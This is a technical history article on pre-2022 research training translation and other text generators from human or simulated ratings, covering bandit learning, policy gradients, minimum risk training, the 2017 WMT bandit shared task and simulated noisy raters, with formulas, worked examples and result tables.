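# Learning from human feedback in machine translation, dialogue and summarization outside OpenAI before 2022

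## Background: learning from scores instead of correct answers

Learning from human feedback means training a machine learning model on people's judgments of its output, such as a star rating for a translation, a click on a search result, or a choice between two summaries. The usual alternative is to train on correct answers written by people. Between 2017 and 2022, OpenAI developed the version of the method that became standard for AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Over roughly the same years, other groups also trained text generators on human judgments, including computational linguists in Heidelberg, researchers at Maryland and MIT, and eBay's translation team. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) list some of that work on translation and dialogue as an influence on InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner.

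### How a model writes a sentence

Many of these systems were sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that take in one string of words and put out another. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, gave an early design for translation. One network turns the source sentence into a long list of numbers. A second network starts from that list and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming first. The system picks a word, feeds it back in, gets fresh probabilities for the next position, and carries on until it picks a special symbol for the end of the sentence. The probability of a whole translation $y$ of a source sentence $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its words:

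$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Researchers who come from reinforcement learning call such a model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

Models are normally trained to reproduce a human-written text, called the reference. Sutskever and colleagues, for example, used 12 million English sentences with French translations and adjusted their network to raise the log probability of each reference translation.

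Training on reference texts works well but has known faults. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called one of them exposure bias. In training, the network always gets the reference's words as its history. In use it gets its own words, including its mistakes, so one early error puts it in a situation that training never covered, and more errors follow. They also pointed out that training scores one word at a time, while people who assess a translation look at the whole sentence. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, added that this kind of training doesn't distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym, because it treats both only as departures from the reference.

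### Ratings in place of references

The more practical complaint was that correct answers take skill and time to produce. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) argued in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* that writing a reference or correcting a machine's draft takes professional skill, while a layperson can judge whether a translation is any good. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006), annotators took three to seven minutes per sentence on average to edit machine output until it was fluent and had the right meaning. Rating takes far less work, and a company whose product already has rating buttons collects ratings for free. Kreutzer and colleagues also suggested inferring feedback from what visitors do with a translated web page. Ratings that users give on purpose are usually called explicit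 feedback, and signals that researchers infer from behaviour are called implicit feedback.

A score gives the learner less information than a correct answer does. With a reference translation, a program can compute a score for any translation the model might produce. A user who gives a translation two stars out of five scores only that translation, without providing a better one or indicating how other candidates would have scored. This is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, where a player who pulls one arm sees what that arm pays and learns nothing about the others. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) brought the idea to translation. Unlike a system that learns by copying references, a system that learns from bandit feedback has to try less likely translations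 now and then to find out whether they score better, so users may sometimes get worse translations.

Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, in their 2023 survey *Bridging the Gap*, define human feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a judgment. Cardinal feedback is a number on a scale for one output, while pairwise feedback is a choice between two. They acknowledge that using a single function is a simplification, since different people can give contradictory judgments of the same text.

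### What BLEU, TER and ROUGE measure

Much of the early work on bandit feedback involved no human raters. Sokolov and colleagues simulated user feedback by automatically scoring outputs against references and showing the learner only the score. Automatic scores therefore serve in this literature as both simulated feedback and the measure of success.

BLEU, the most common automatic metric for translation, measures how many of the output's word sequences also occur in the reference. It is the geometric mean of the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that match, multiplied by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. Researchers usually quote it out of 100. Translation edit rate (TER) counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference (inserting, deleting or replacing a word, or moving a block of words) and divides by the reference's length, so lower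 is better.

An example from Snover and colleagues illustrates both metrics. The reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", and the machine's version is "this week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". The meaning is the same apart from the missing "American", and a reader would have accepted the sentence. TER counts one move, two replacements and one insertion, or 4 edits over 13 words, which gives 31%. For BLEU, the matches are 10 of the output's 12 words, 6 of its 11 pairs, 3 of its 10 triples and 1 of its 9 runs of four. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.351, and multiplying it by a penalty of 0.920 for being one word short gives a score of 32.3 out of 100.

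For summarization, *ROUGE* (2004) introduced four scores that count the word sequences and word pairs a summary shares with human-written ones. They emphasize recall. ROUGE-2, for instance, is the share of the reference summary's word pairs that appear in the summary being scored.

All of these scores reward overlap with one particular wording, which can differ from quality. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued that a better BLEU score is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a better translation, and gave counterexamples. According to Kaitchup's newsletter article *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU*, Freitag and colleagues tuned translation systems to a different metric, BLEURT, in 2022, and human judges found the translations significantly better even though BLEU fell by 8.9 points.

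Training on a score makes the problem worse, as Fernandes and colleagues note. Ranzato and colleagues trained the same headline-writing model once on BLEU and once on ROUGE-2. The version trained on BLEU reached 9.32 BLEU, while the version trained on ROUGE-2 reached only 5.80, below the 8.16 of a model trained to reproduce reference headlines. On ROUGE-2, the version trained on that metric scored 16.22 and the version trained on BLEU scored 15.1. So when a system learns from a simulated user's BLEU scores and its own BLEU rises, the experiment shows that the algorithm can improve a score using weak feedback. Finding out whether people would like the output requires asking people.

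### The policy gradient

A star rating gives no hint of which word to change, and nobody can differentiate it with respect to the network's parameters, so ordinary training has nothing to work with. Reinforcement learning already had a way round this, the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992, which Ranzato and colleagues applied to summaries, translations and image captions. It belongs to a class of methods called policy gradients. The aim is to maximise the expected score $r$ of outputs drawn from the model, and the gradient of that expectation is

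$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $b$ is a number called the baseline, typically an average of recent scores. The formula needs the derivative of the model's own log probability, which is easy to compute, and never that of the score. In practice the system draws one output, gets its score, and takes a small step: if the score is above the baseline the output becomes more probable, and if it is below, less.

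Suppose a system has to translate the German sentence "Der Zug hat Verspätung". It gives probability 0.30 to translation A, "The train is late", 0.50 to translation B, "The train has lateness", and 0.20 to a third candidate. Users rate translations from 0 to 1, and the four ratings so far average 0.5. The system then samples A for one user and B for the next. The baseline is the average of all scores to date, including the current one, as in one of the variants Kreutzer and colleagues tested.

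| Translation shown | Score | Running average | Difference | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.50 | | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.56 | +0.24 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

(The probabilities assume a step size of 1 on the three candidates' raw scores, before the network turns them into probabilities.) A's probability rises when the first user likes it, and rises again when the second user dislikes B, because the probabilities must add up to one. Without a baseline, the second step would have made B more probable despite the dislike, because its rating of 0.4 is above zero. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected update, since the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ over the model's own outputs is zero. Over very many ratings, the method would favour A with or without a baseline. With one rating per sentence,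 the noise matters a great deal, and the baseline removes some of it.

The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, so the same score weights the update for every word. If a user gives a ten-word translation a low score because of one wrong noun, the update also penalizes the nine correct words. It takes many ratings of many sentences to identify the noun as the error.

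A model that learns from scores also needs a good starting point. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word strings, and a model that begins by guessing at random will almost never produce one that earns a useful score. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time, so they trained on references first, then applied the policy gradient to the last few words of each sentence and gradually extended it towards the beginning. Kreutzer and colleagues likewise began with a translation model trained on references from another domain. In this setting, ratings replace the references for the new domain, but the system still needed references to learn to translate in the first place.

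### Minimum risk training

A single draw per sentence is a thin basis for learning. Where several scored outputs are available, a steadier method exists, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, carried over from older translation systems to neural ones. They drew up to 100 translations of each source sentence, added the reference to the set $S$, and gave each candidate a loss $\Delta$, such as its negative BLEU score. They then rescaled the model's probabilities so that they add up to one within the set:

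$$Q(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\Delta(y)$$

Training lowers the risk by shifting probability towards the candidates with the lowest loss. In the paper's example, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has a risk of −0.50, and one that gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a risk of −0.83.

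The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much the model's own probabilities affect each candidate's weight. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used only 20 samples and, following Shen and colleagues, set $\alpha$ to 0.005. At that value, a candidate a thousand times more probable than another gets only about 3.5% more weight, so the candidates are weighted almost equally. The method needs no separate baseline because the gradient already subtracts the set's weighted average loss from each candidate's loss.

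Minimum risk training is hard to apply to learning from people because every sample needs a score. A program can score samples automatically by comparing them with a reference, but no eBay customer will rate a hundred versions of one product title. That is why Kreutzer and colleagues described their own setting, with one score per sentence, as much harder. Minimum risk training is still used, and *Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation* (2026) applies it to small language models that write structured reports.

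### The assistant recipe

OpenAI's line of work reached the same policy gradient by another road. In its mature form, which Ouyang and colleagues set out in March 2022, it has four steps:

1. Pretrain a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text.
2. Tune it on demonstrations, that is, responses that people wrote to show the behaviour they want.
3. Have people compare several of the model's outputs for the same input, and fit a reward model to their choices, so that it predicts a score for outputs nobody has judged.
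4. Train the language model by reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score, with a KL penalty, a cost on moving its output probabilities away from those of the model it started from.

The third step was developed first, for tasks that didn't involve language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Such programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far too many for a person to score. So the researchers showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers and trained the programs on the model's predicted rewards.

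In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text. They started from a pretrained language model, asked people to pick the best of four continuations, and added the KL penalty, but collected no demonstrations. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used all four steps for one task, summarizing Reddit posts. The demonstrations were summaries that the posters had written themselves. InstructGPT applied the same steps to whatever instructions people typed in.

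This recipe differs from bandit translation, as Kreutzer and colleagues framed it in 2017, because it uses a reward model. With this model, the reinforcement learning step can draw and score as many outputs as the computing budget allows, and people need only judge enough of them to keep the reward model accurate. Researchers outside OpenAI also used comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues gave a version of their algorithm that learns from preferences between two translations, though the judgments were simulated. Ziegler and colleagues preferred comparisons to ratings because, in early trials, people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores when asked for an absolute number, as a star rating requires.

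## Learning to translate from one score per sentence, 2015 to 2017

Artem Sokolov and Stefan Riezler, computational linguists at Heidelberg University, and Tanguy Urvoy of Orange Labs presented bandit structured prediction, their version of learning from bandit feedback, at a translation conference in Miami in 2015. It is called "structured" because the output is a whole sentence instead of one label from a short list. For each sentence, the system samples one translation from its own probabilities, gets one score and adjusts its parameters. Over the next two years the group, now with Julia Kreutzer, tried other training objectives, moved from older statistical systems to neural ones, and ran a public competition with Amazon.

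Every score in these experiments came from an automatic metric and a hidden reference, not from a person. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) described all earlier bandit learning for translation as restricted to simulation. A metric always gives the same translation the same score, but human raters are inconsistent, and in 2017 a Maryland group began to simulate this.

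### Adjusting fifteen weights

The 2015 system was not neural. It assembled translations from stored phrase pairs, listed up to 5,000 candidates per sentence, and ranked them by a weighted sum of 15 features, such as how natural the English looked to a language model, or how far the phrases had moved from their original order. Learning left the candidates alone and changed only the 15 weights. With $\phi(x,y)$ for the features of translation $y$ and $w$ for the weights, the system turned its ranking into probabilities,

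$$p_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot \phi(x,y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w \cdot \phi(x,y'))}$$

and after sampling a translation $\tilde y$ and receiving its loss $\Delta(\tilde y)$, a number from 0 (perfect) to 1, it updated the weights with a step size $\gamma$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \gamma\,\Delta(\tilde y)\,\big(\phi(x,\tilde y) - \mathbb{E}_{p_w}[\phi(x,y)]\big)$$

The bracket is the sample's features minus the average features of all candidates. It is also the gradient of $\log p_w(\tilde y \mid x)$, so the update is a policy gradient step that uses a loss instead of a reward and has no baseline.

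Suppose the system gives translations A and B equal probability, and its only feature is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the feature's average is 0.5. A has a loss of 0.2 and B a loss of 0.4, so the feature's weight should rise. If the system samples B, the weight rises by $0.2\gamma$. If it samples A, the weight falls by $0.1\gamma$, even though A is better, because the rule lowers the probability of every sampled translation that isn't perfect, though by less for better ones. On average the weight rises by $0.05\gamma$ per round, but the individual steps are noisy.

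Sokolov and colleagues tried this on French-English translation. They took a system trained on 1.6 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament and adapted it to news commentary with simulated scores on 43,194 sentences, in up to 100 passes. BLEU rose from 25.79 to 27.05. Tuning the same weights on 1,057 sentences with references raised it to 28.54, so the scores gave a little under half of that improvement. With so few weights to set, a thousand references help a lot. Sokolov and colleagues aimed to cover situations where nobody can supply references, and wrote that they did not hope to beat training on references where they exist.

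The same paper included a rival method, dueling bandits, which nudges the weights in a random direction, translates the sentence with both settings, and keeps the nudge if the new translation scores better. It reached 27.31 and improved more smoothly because it relies only on which of the two scores is higher, but it needs two judgments per sentence.

### Three objectives compared

That hint about comparisons shaped the next two papers, both from 2016. In *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues wrote that the 2015 algorithm needed impractically many rounds of feedback. The algorithm also asked users for numbers, which are arguably harder to give than a preference. Sokolov and colleagues compared three objectives.

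Expected loss is the 2015 rule above. Pairwise preference learning samples two translations, one from the model's probabilities and one from the probabilities with every weight's sign flipped, which favour translations the model scores as bad. The user says only which is better. If the user prefers the first, the loss is zero and the model doesn't change; otherwise, the update makes the model more likely to produce the second.

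Cross-entropy minimization uses a gain $g = 1 - \Delta$ and divides it by the probability of the sampled translation:

$$w \leftarrow w + \gamma\,\frac{g(\tilde y)}{p_w(\tilde y \mid x)}\,\big(\phi(x,\tilde y) - \mathbb{E}_{p_w}[\phi(x,y)]\big)$$

The division corrects for the model sampling high-probability outputs more often. It also makes the objective convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the overall minimum. In theory this should make learning much faster, because a strongly convex objective needs about ten times as many rounds to shrink the remaining error tenfold, while the other two objectives need about a hundred times as many.

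In practice, the pairwise method usually needed the fewest rounds. The table gives the French-English results for two setups. In the first, the system re-ranked a fixed list of candidates using 15 weights. In the second, it ran a new search for translations after each update, using around 200,000 features.

| Objective | Rounds, fixed list | BLEU | Rounds, fresh search | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
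| (before learning) | | 25.88 | | 26.51 |
| Expected loss | 3.8 million | 26.89 | 370,000 | 26.67 |
| Pairwise preference | 1.2 million | 27.45 | 115,000 | 27.33 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.2 million | 27.63 | 281,000 | 27.13 |
| (tuned on references) | | 28.41 | | 28.31 |

"Rounds" here means the number of judgments before the system peaked on a development set. That set had references, so a live system would also need some references, or another way to decide when to stop. A method can peak earlier and still perform worse. On a handwriting task, the pairwise method peaked after 9.3 million rounds and got 33% of the letters wrong, while expected loss peaked after 14.4 million and got 26% wrong.

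Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, explained why theory and practice diverged. The theoretical rates leave out a constant that grows with the variance of the updates, which is how much they vary from one sample to the next. In the fresh-search experiment, with the same step size for all methods, they estimated this variance at 35 for cross-entropy, about 0.0003 for expected loss and about 0.00004 for the pairwise method with yes-or-no feedback. The variance for cross-entropy is high because its updates are divided by the translation's probability. A translation with probability 0.005 gets an update 200 times larger than its gain alone would give, and the researchers had to cap the factor at 200.

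Even the fastest of these runs used 115,000 comparisons, which would take people about 320 hours at ten seconds each, and it raised BLEU by 0.8 points.

### Neural translation and the average score

In 2017 Kreutzer and colleagues applied the method to neural networks, which sample a translation word by word. They changed only the sampling and the gradient. They again started with a system trained on parliamentary text, this time adapting it to news commentary and TED talks. They simulated the scores with gGLEU, a metric related to BLEU and designed for single sentences.

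A neural network has millions of parameters and noisy updates do it more harm, so the paper put much of its effort into reducing variance. Its tool was the control variate, a standard trick from simulation. Take the noisy update $X = \Delta(\tilde y)\,\nabla \log p(\tilde y \mid x)$ and find a second quantity $Y$ that has an average of zero and tends to move with $X$. Subtracting a multiple $c$ of $Y$ leaves the average update where it was and changes its variance to

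$$\mathrm{Var}(X - cY) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

If $X$ and $Y$ move together closely enough, the last term outweighs the second and the variance falls. The simplest choice of $Y$ is the running average of past scores times the $\nabla \log p$ that appears in $X$. This is the policy gradient's baseline, and it moves with $X$ because both contain that factor.

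In the choice between A and B, the two possible steps without a baseline were $-0.1\gamma$ and $+0.2\gamma$, which average $0.05\gamma$ with a standard deviation three times that size. Once the system subtracts the average loss of 0.3, sampling A gives $-\gamma(0.2-0.3)(0.5) = +0.05\gamma$, and sampling B gives $-\gamma(0.4-0.3)(-0.5) = +0.05\gamma$. Both steps now equal the average step. Real training keeps much of its noise, since some sentences are harder than others and a single running average can't adjust for each sentence's difficulty.

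Subtracting the average score as a baseline improved learning. On news commentary, a system that builds words from smaller pieces started at 27.20 BLEU, and learning from scores raised it to 30.09 without the baseline and 31.28 with it. Further training on reference translations instead reached 33.31, so learning from scores with the baseline closed about two thirds of the gap. On TED talks, the gain was 5.89 points with the baseline and 4.18 without. Learning from scores also did less damage to the system's performance on parliamentary text, its original domain, where it lost about 2 points, compared with more than 4 for the reference-trained system.

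A second control variate, $\nabla \log p$ with a separate $c$ for each parameter, made little difference. The paper's formula for the best $c$ divides the covariance by $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, but minimizing the expression above shows that the divisor should be $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. If the code followed the printed formula, the experiment did not test the idea fairly.

Pairwise learning lost most of its advantage in the move. It still finished in far fewer rounds, but it gained at most 1.79 points on news commentary and nothing significant on TED talks. Drawing every word from the reversed probabilities produced text that was neither fluent nor related to the source. The researchers therefore used the reversed probabilities at only one randomly chosen position, so the two translations in a pair differed only slightly.

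The run that reached 31.28 used 755,000 scores on 40,000 training sentences, or about 19 different translations of each sentence, each scored separately. A user who reads a page once would not give nearly that many scores per sentence, and systems in the Amazon competition did not get repeated scores for a sentence either.

### The 2017 shared task with Amazon

*A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes the contest, which ran at that year's Conference on Machine Translation. Entrants had to adapt a German-English system trained mostly on news, parliamentary and web text to product descriptions from Amazon. A service on Amazon's cloud sent out one German text at a time, accepted one English translation of it, and returned a score between 0 and 1. Entrants had to submit a translation before they could receive the next text.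 They could practise on 40,000 texts. The real run had 1,297,974, and entrants had to translate a fixed number within a set period to qualify for the final evaluation. Their starting systems could use only a fixed list of public data, but they could use the scores however they liked.

WMT (2017), the host conference, announced that scores would come from a combination of several quality models, but the score used was a smoothed BLEU for each text against one reference. The references were machine translations that editors had corrected under Amazon's rules for its website, which let them rewrite for readability and drop irrelevant details. For "für starke, glänzende nägel" (for strong, shiny nails) the reference was "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine". About half the pairs came from editing in the opposite direction, English to German, and the organizers reversed these to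 add noise. *LIMSI Submission for WMT’17 Shared Task on Bandit Learning* (Wisniewski, 2017) reports that "Simply brilliant and totally cool !", a faithful translation, scored 0.009, while a product number copied unchanged scored 1. The scores were therefore consistent but often a poor guide to quality.

The organizers entered several systems, as did teams from Maryland and from LIMSI, a French laboratory. The main measure was the sum of all scores over the run, so any bad translations a system produced while experimenting lowered its total. The table also gives the average score per text, which is the sum divided by 1,297,974.

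| System | Learned from scores | Sum of scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| German text copied unchanged | no | 64,482 | 0.050 |
| Phrase-based, fixed | no | 229,622 | 0.177 |
| Phrase-based, best of three learners | yes | 225,535 | 0.174 |
| Neural, fixed | no | 222,066 | 0.171 |
| Neural, expected loss | yes | 237,663 | 0.183 |
| Neural, expected loss, average subtracted | yes | 212,703 | 0.164 |
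| Maryland, data selection | no | 248,333 | 0.191 |
| Neural, trained on the hidden references | no | 780,580 | 0.601 |

One learner beat its starting point, by 7%. None of the three phrase-based learners beat theirs, although the paper concludes that both kinds of learner outperformed their fixed counterparts. The best entry did not use the scores. The last row is a generous upper bound, because that system had trained on reference translations of the same texts it then translated.

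Subtracting the average score had improved BLEU by more than a point a few months earlier, but this time it left the neural learner worse than the system it started from. The organizers do not explain why. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis covering these experiments, Kreutzer (2020) calls variance reduction "very effective", which is fair for the earlier experiments but not for this one.

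The organizers also hid the same 4,000 texts at twelve points in the sequence to track progress. The fixed systems stayed ahead throughout on BLEU computed over the whole set, the usual measure, but the neural learner caught up with them on the average of the single-text scores, which the learners were trained to raise.

Sharaf, Feng and colleagues (2017) explain in *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* how the Maryland team won without learning from scores. They collected German product texts from the service in advance and trained one language model on those and another on the general data. They then used the two models to select the general sentence pairs whose German side most resembled product text. Training on the top 30% of the data rather than all of it raised average BLEU on the contest texts from 18.65 to 20.13. The method needs no feedback,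 only source sentences, which a company running a translation service already has.

LIMSI's entry came closest to the later idea of a reward model. Wisniewski fitted a linear model to predict the score of any translation from 32 features, and used the predictions to search for better translations. A second algorithm, UCB1, decided for each text whether to trust the adapted system or the original. It picks the option with the highest

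$$\bar x_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log t}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar x_j$ is option $j$'s average score so far, $n_j$ the number of times the algorithm has chosen it, and $t$ the number of rounds. An option can therefore win by scoring well or by having had few chances. UCB1 chose the original system 91% of the time on the practice texts, and the combination still collected fewer points than the original alone, 6,534 against 6,970. One of Wisniewski's suspicions was that the predictions were too inaccurate to pick out good translations, and the figures support it. The mean squared error was about 0.06, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 0.24, when the average score was only about 0.17.

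The Maryland team also tried adding reinforcement learning to its data selection. Instead of a running average, it used a critic, a second network that predicts the final score from the words so far and so gives each word its own baseline. On the practice texts, sampling translations to explore lowered BLEU by about 3 points at first, and the system needed about 40,000 scores to recover. It might have needed more if the critic had not already trained on 320,000 scores from the same practice service. On the contest texts, a bug sent some translations in the wrong order and drove some scores to nearly zero, so those results are not a reliable test of the method.

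In a simulation, a system can produce 40,000 worse translations without any user having to read them. In *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 Heidelberg University blog post, Riezler called exploration prohibitive in commercial systems because users would see such translations. By then, the group had turned to learning from logs of translations users had already seen.

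## Imitating noisy human raters in simulation, 2017

The Heidelberg experiments trained the learner on the same score that the researchers later used to judge it. Human raters disagree with one another, have only a few star ratings to choose from, and can be strict or lenient. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested how well a translation system learns when its scores have these faults. The University of Maryland's entry in the Amazon competition, which Khanh Nguyen and Hal Daumé also worked on, used the same learning algorithm.

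Khanh Nguyen and coauthors simulated human ratings instead of collecting them. They computed BLEU scores from references, distorted the scores to resemble human ratings, and measured how much the system still improved. They wanted to find out whether learning from real ratings was feasible before paying for a full user study. Some platforms already had a way to collect such ratings. Facebook, for example, let people give a machine translation one to five stars. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Nguyen later described the paper as the first to show the potential of noisy ratings for training text generators.

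### Predicting the score from the words so far

In place of the Heidelberg group's running average, the system uses a critic, the network that predicts the final score from the words so far. The method is called advantage actor-critic, and other researchers had published it in 2016. The "actor" is the translation model, and the "advantage" is the gap between the actual score and the critic's prediction. Each round has four steps:

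1. The translation model samples one translation $\hat y$ of the source sentence $x$.
2. The simulated rater returns one score, $R(\hat y)$.
3. For every word, the system subtracts the critic's prediction just before that word from the score, and uses the gap to make the word more or less probable.
4. The system adjusts the critic so that its predictions for this sentence move closer to the score.

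The third step is a policy gradient update whose baseline changes from word to word:

$$\sum_t \big(R(\hat y) - V(\hat y_{<t})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat y_t \mid \hat y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\hat y_{<t}$ stands for the words before position $t$, and $V$ is the critic's prediction. In the fourth step the critic minimizes the sum of the squared differences $(V(\hat y_{<t}) - R(\hat y))^2$.

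If the model samples "The train has lateness" for the earlier German sentence "Der Zug hat Verspätung" and gets a score of 0.4, the signals are as follows, using invented predictions from the critic.

| Word | Prediction before the word | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.58 | −0.18 |
| train | 0.58 | −0.18 |
| has | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| lateness | 0.45 | −0.05 |

After "The train has", the critic already predicts a mediocre score, so "lateness" gets only a small penalty. "The" and "train" still get an undeserved penalty, but this evens out over many samples because good translations that start the same way raise the probability of these words again. A running average would have given all four words the same signal.

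Unlike the reward model used to train assistants, the critic only supplies a baseline, so the system still needs a new rating for every translation it samples.

### Why the earlier critic failed without references

Nguyen and colleagues first tried a more ambitious design from Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*. That critic gives a value $Q(a)$ to every word $a$ in the vocabulary at every position, namely the score to expect if that word comes next. The update then covers the whole vocabulary instead of only the sampled word:

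$$\sum_t \sum_a Q(a;\, \hat y_{<t})\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(a \mid \hat y_{<t}, x)$$

In principle, the model can then learn from one sampled translation about words it didn't choose. Bahdanau and colleagues raised German-English BLEU from 19.33 to 21.66 this way when the model picked its most probable word at each step. But they trained with reference translations, and Nguyen and colleagues could not get reasonable results without them.

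One reason is that Bahdanau's critic took the reference translation as input. BLEU depends only on the output and the reference, so a critic given both can come close to calculating the score, while a critic without the reference can only estimate it.

Reference translations also let Bahdanau and colleagues score unfinished translations. They computed BLEU after every word and credited each word with the change, whereas a user rates only the finished sentence. Nguyen and colleagues stressed this difference, but it probably explains only a small part of the failure. When Bahdanau and colleagues withheld the score until the sentence was finished, their best validation BLEU fell from 23.16 to just 22.61.

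Rare words caused more trouble. The critic learns a word's value only when the model samples that word, so it extrapolates the values of thousands of others. Some of these values are far too high, and the update uses all of them. Bahdanau and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the values towards their average. Without it, validation BLEU fell to 20.55. Nguyen and colleagues considered the penalty an ad hoc fix that added settings to tune.

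A critic that predicts one number per position avoids the problem, because a rare word affects the expected score only in proportion to its tiny probability. With the paper's 500-number hidden state and 50,000-word vocabulary, its last layer also needs just 500 weights, compared with 25 million for a critic that scores every word. Bahdanau and colleagues had tried using their own critic only as a baseline. This beat their full method on German-English, with a BLEU of 22.24, but the full method did better on a much larger English-French dataset.

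### Three ways to distort a score

Nguyen and colleagues used sentence-level BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, to simulate an expert's ideal rating, then distorted that score in three ways.

The first distortion imitates a rating scale with few steps. It rounds the score $s$ to the nearest multiple of $1/g$, so $g=5$ allows six ratings and $g=1$ allows only 0 and 1.

The second adds random noise. To make it realistic, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 translations that several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had each rated for a translation evaluation. They treated a translation's average rating as its true quality and fitted two straight lines to the spread around it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation is

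$$\sigma(s) = \begin{cases} 0.64\,s - 0.02 & \text{if } s < 50 \\ 67 - 0.67\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Raters agree about very bad and very good translations but disagree about middling ones, where the standard deviation of their ratings exceeds 30 points. The simulated rating is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $s$ and variance $\lambda\sigma(s)^2$, so $\lambda=1$ reproduces the variance of the human ratings. The workers were not experts, although Nguyen and colleagues presented this as the noise of expert raters. Real experts may be more consistent.

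The third distortion, skew, replaces $s$ with $s^\rho$. Values of $\rho$ above 1 imitate a harsh rater and values below 1 a generous one.

The German-English system's average score before it learned from feedback was 0.38. The table carries a translation with that score through each distortion.

| Distortion | Setting | Rating the system receives |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | $g=5$ | 0.4 |
| Rounding | $g=1$ | 0 |
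| Noise | $\lambda=0.2$ | usually between 0.27 and 0.49 |
| Noise | $\lambda=1$ | usually between 0.14 and 0.62 |
| Skew, harsh | $\rho=4$ | 0.02 |
| Skew, generous | $\rho=0.25$ | 0.79 |

("Usually" means within one standard deviation, or about two thirds of the time.) Since $\lambda$ multiplies the variance, setting it to 0.2 still leaves a standard deviation 45% as large as that of the human ratings.

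Skew is the mildest of the three for a learner, because it never changes which of two translations scores higher, and the critic can adapt to a scale that is too low or too high. This holds only if every rater has the same skew. Nguyen and colleagues noted that real non-experts tend to split into harsh and generous groups, but they gave all raters in a run the same $\rho$. If half the raters had $\rho=2$ and half had $\rho=0.5$, the translation in the table would get 0.14 from the first group and 0.62 from the second. That spread is about as large as the human-level noise, so a mixed crowd would probably do more harm than the skew experiments suggest.

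### Results with undistorted scores

The texts were transcripts of TED talks, in German and Chinese with English translations. Nguyen and colleagues trained each system on about 190,000 sentence pairs with references, then let it learn from about 165,000 sentences with one score each. They also trained the critic in advance on undistorted scores.

They reported per-sentence BLEU, the average score of the translations that the system sampled while learning, as a stand-in for users' satisfaction during that time. They also reported held-out BLEU, the usual score for a whole test set that the system never trained on. The table compares the gain from learning from scores with the gain from one pass of training on reference translations of the same sentences. "Fully trained" systems had ten passes of ordinary training beforehand, and "weakly trained" ones had one.

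| System | Measure | Start | Gain from scores | Gain from references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, fully trained | per-sentence | 38.26 | +2.82 | +0.07 |
| | held-out | 24.94 | +1.82 | +1.48 |
| Chinese, fully trained | per-sentence | 32.79 | +1.08 | +0.36 |
| | held-out | 13.73 | +0.86 | +1.18 |
| German, weakly trained | per-sentence | 19.15 | +7.07 | +2.94 |
| | held-out | 19.63 | +1.61 | +3.94 |
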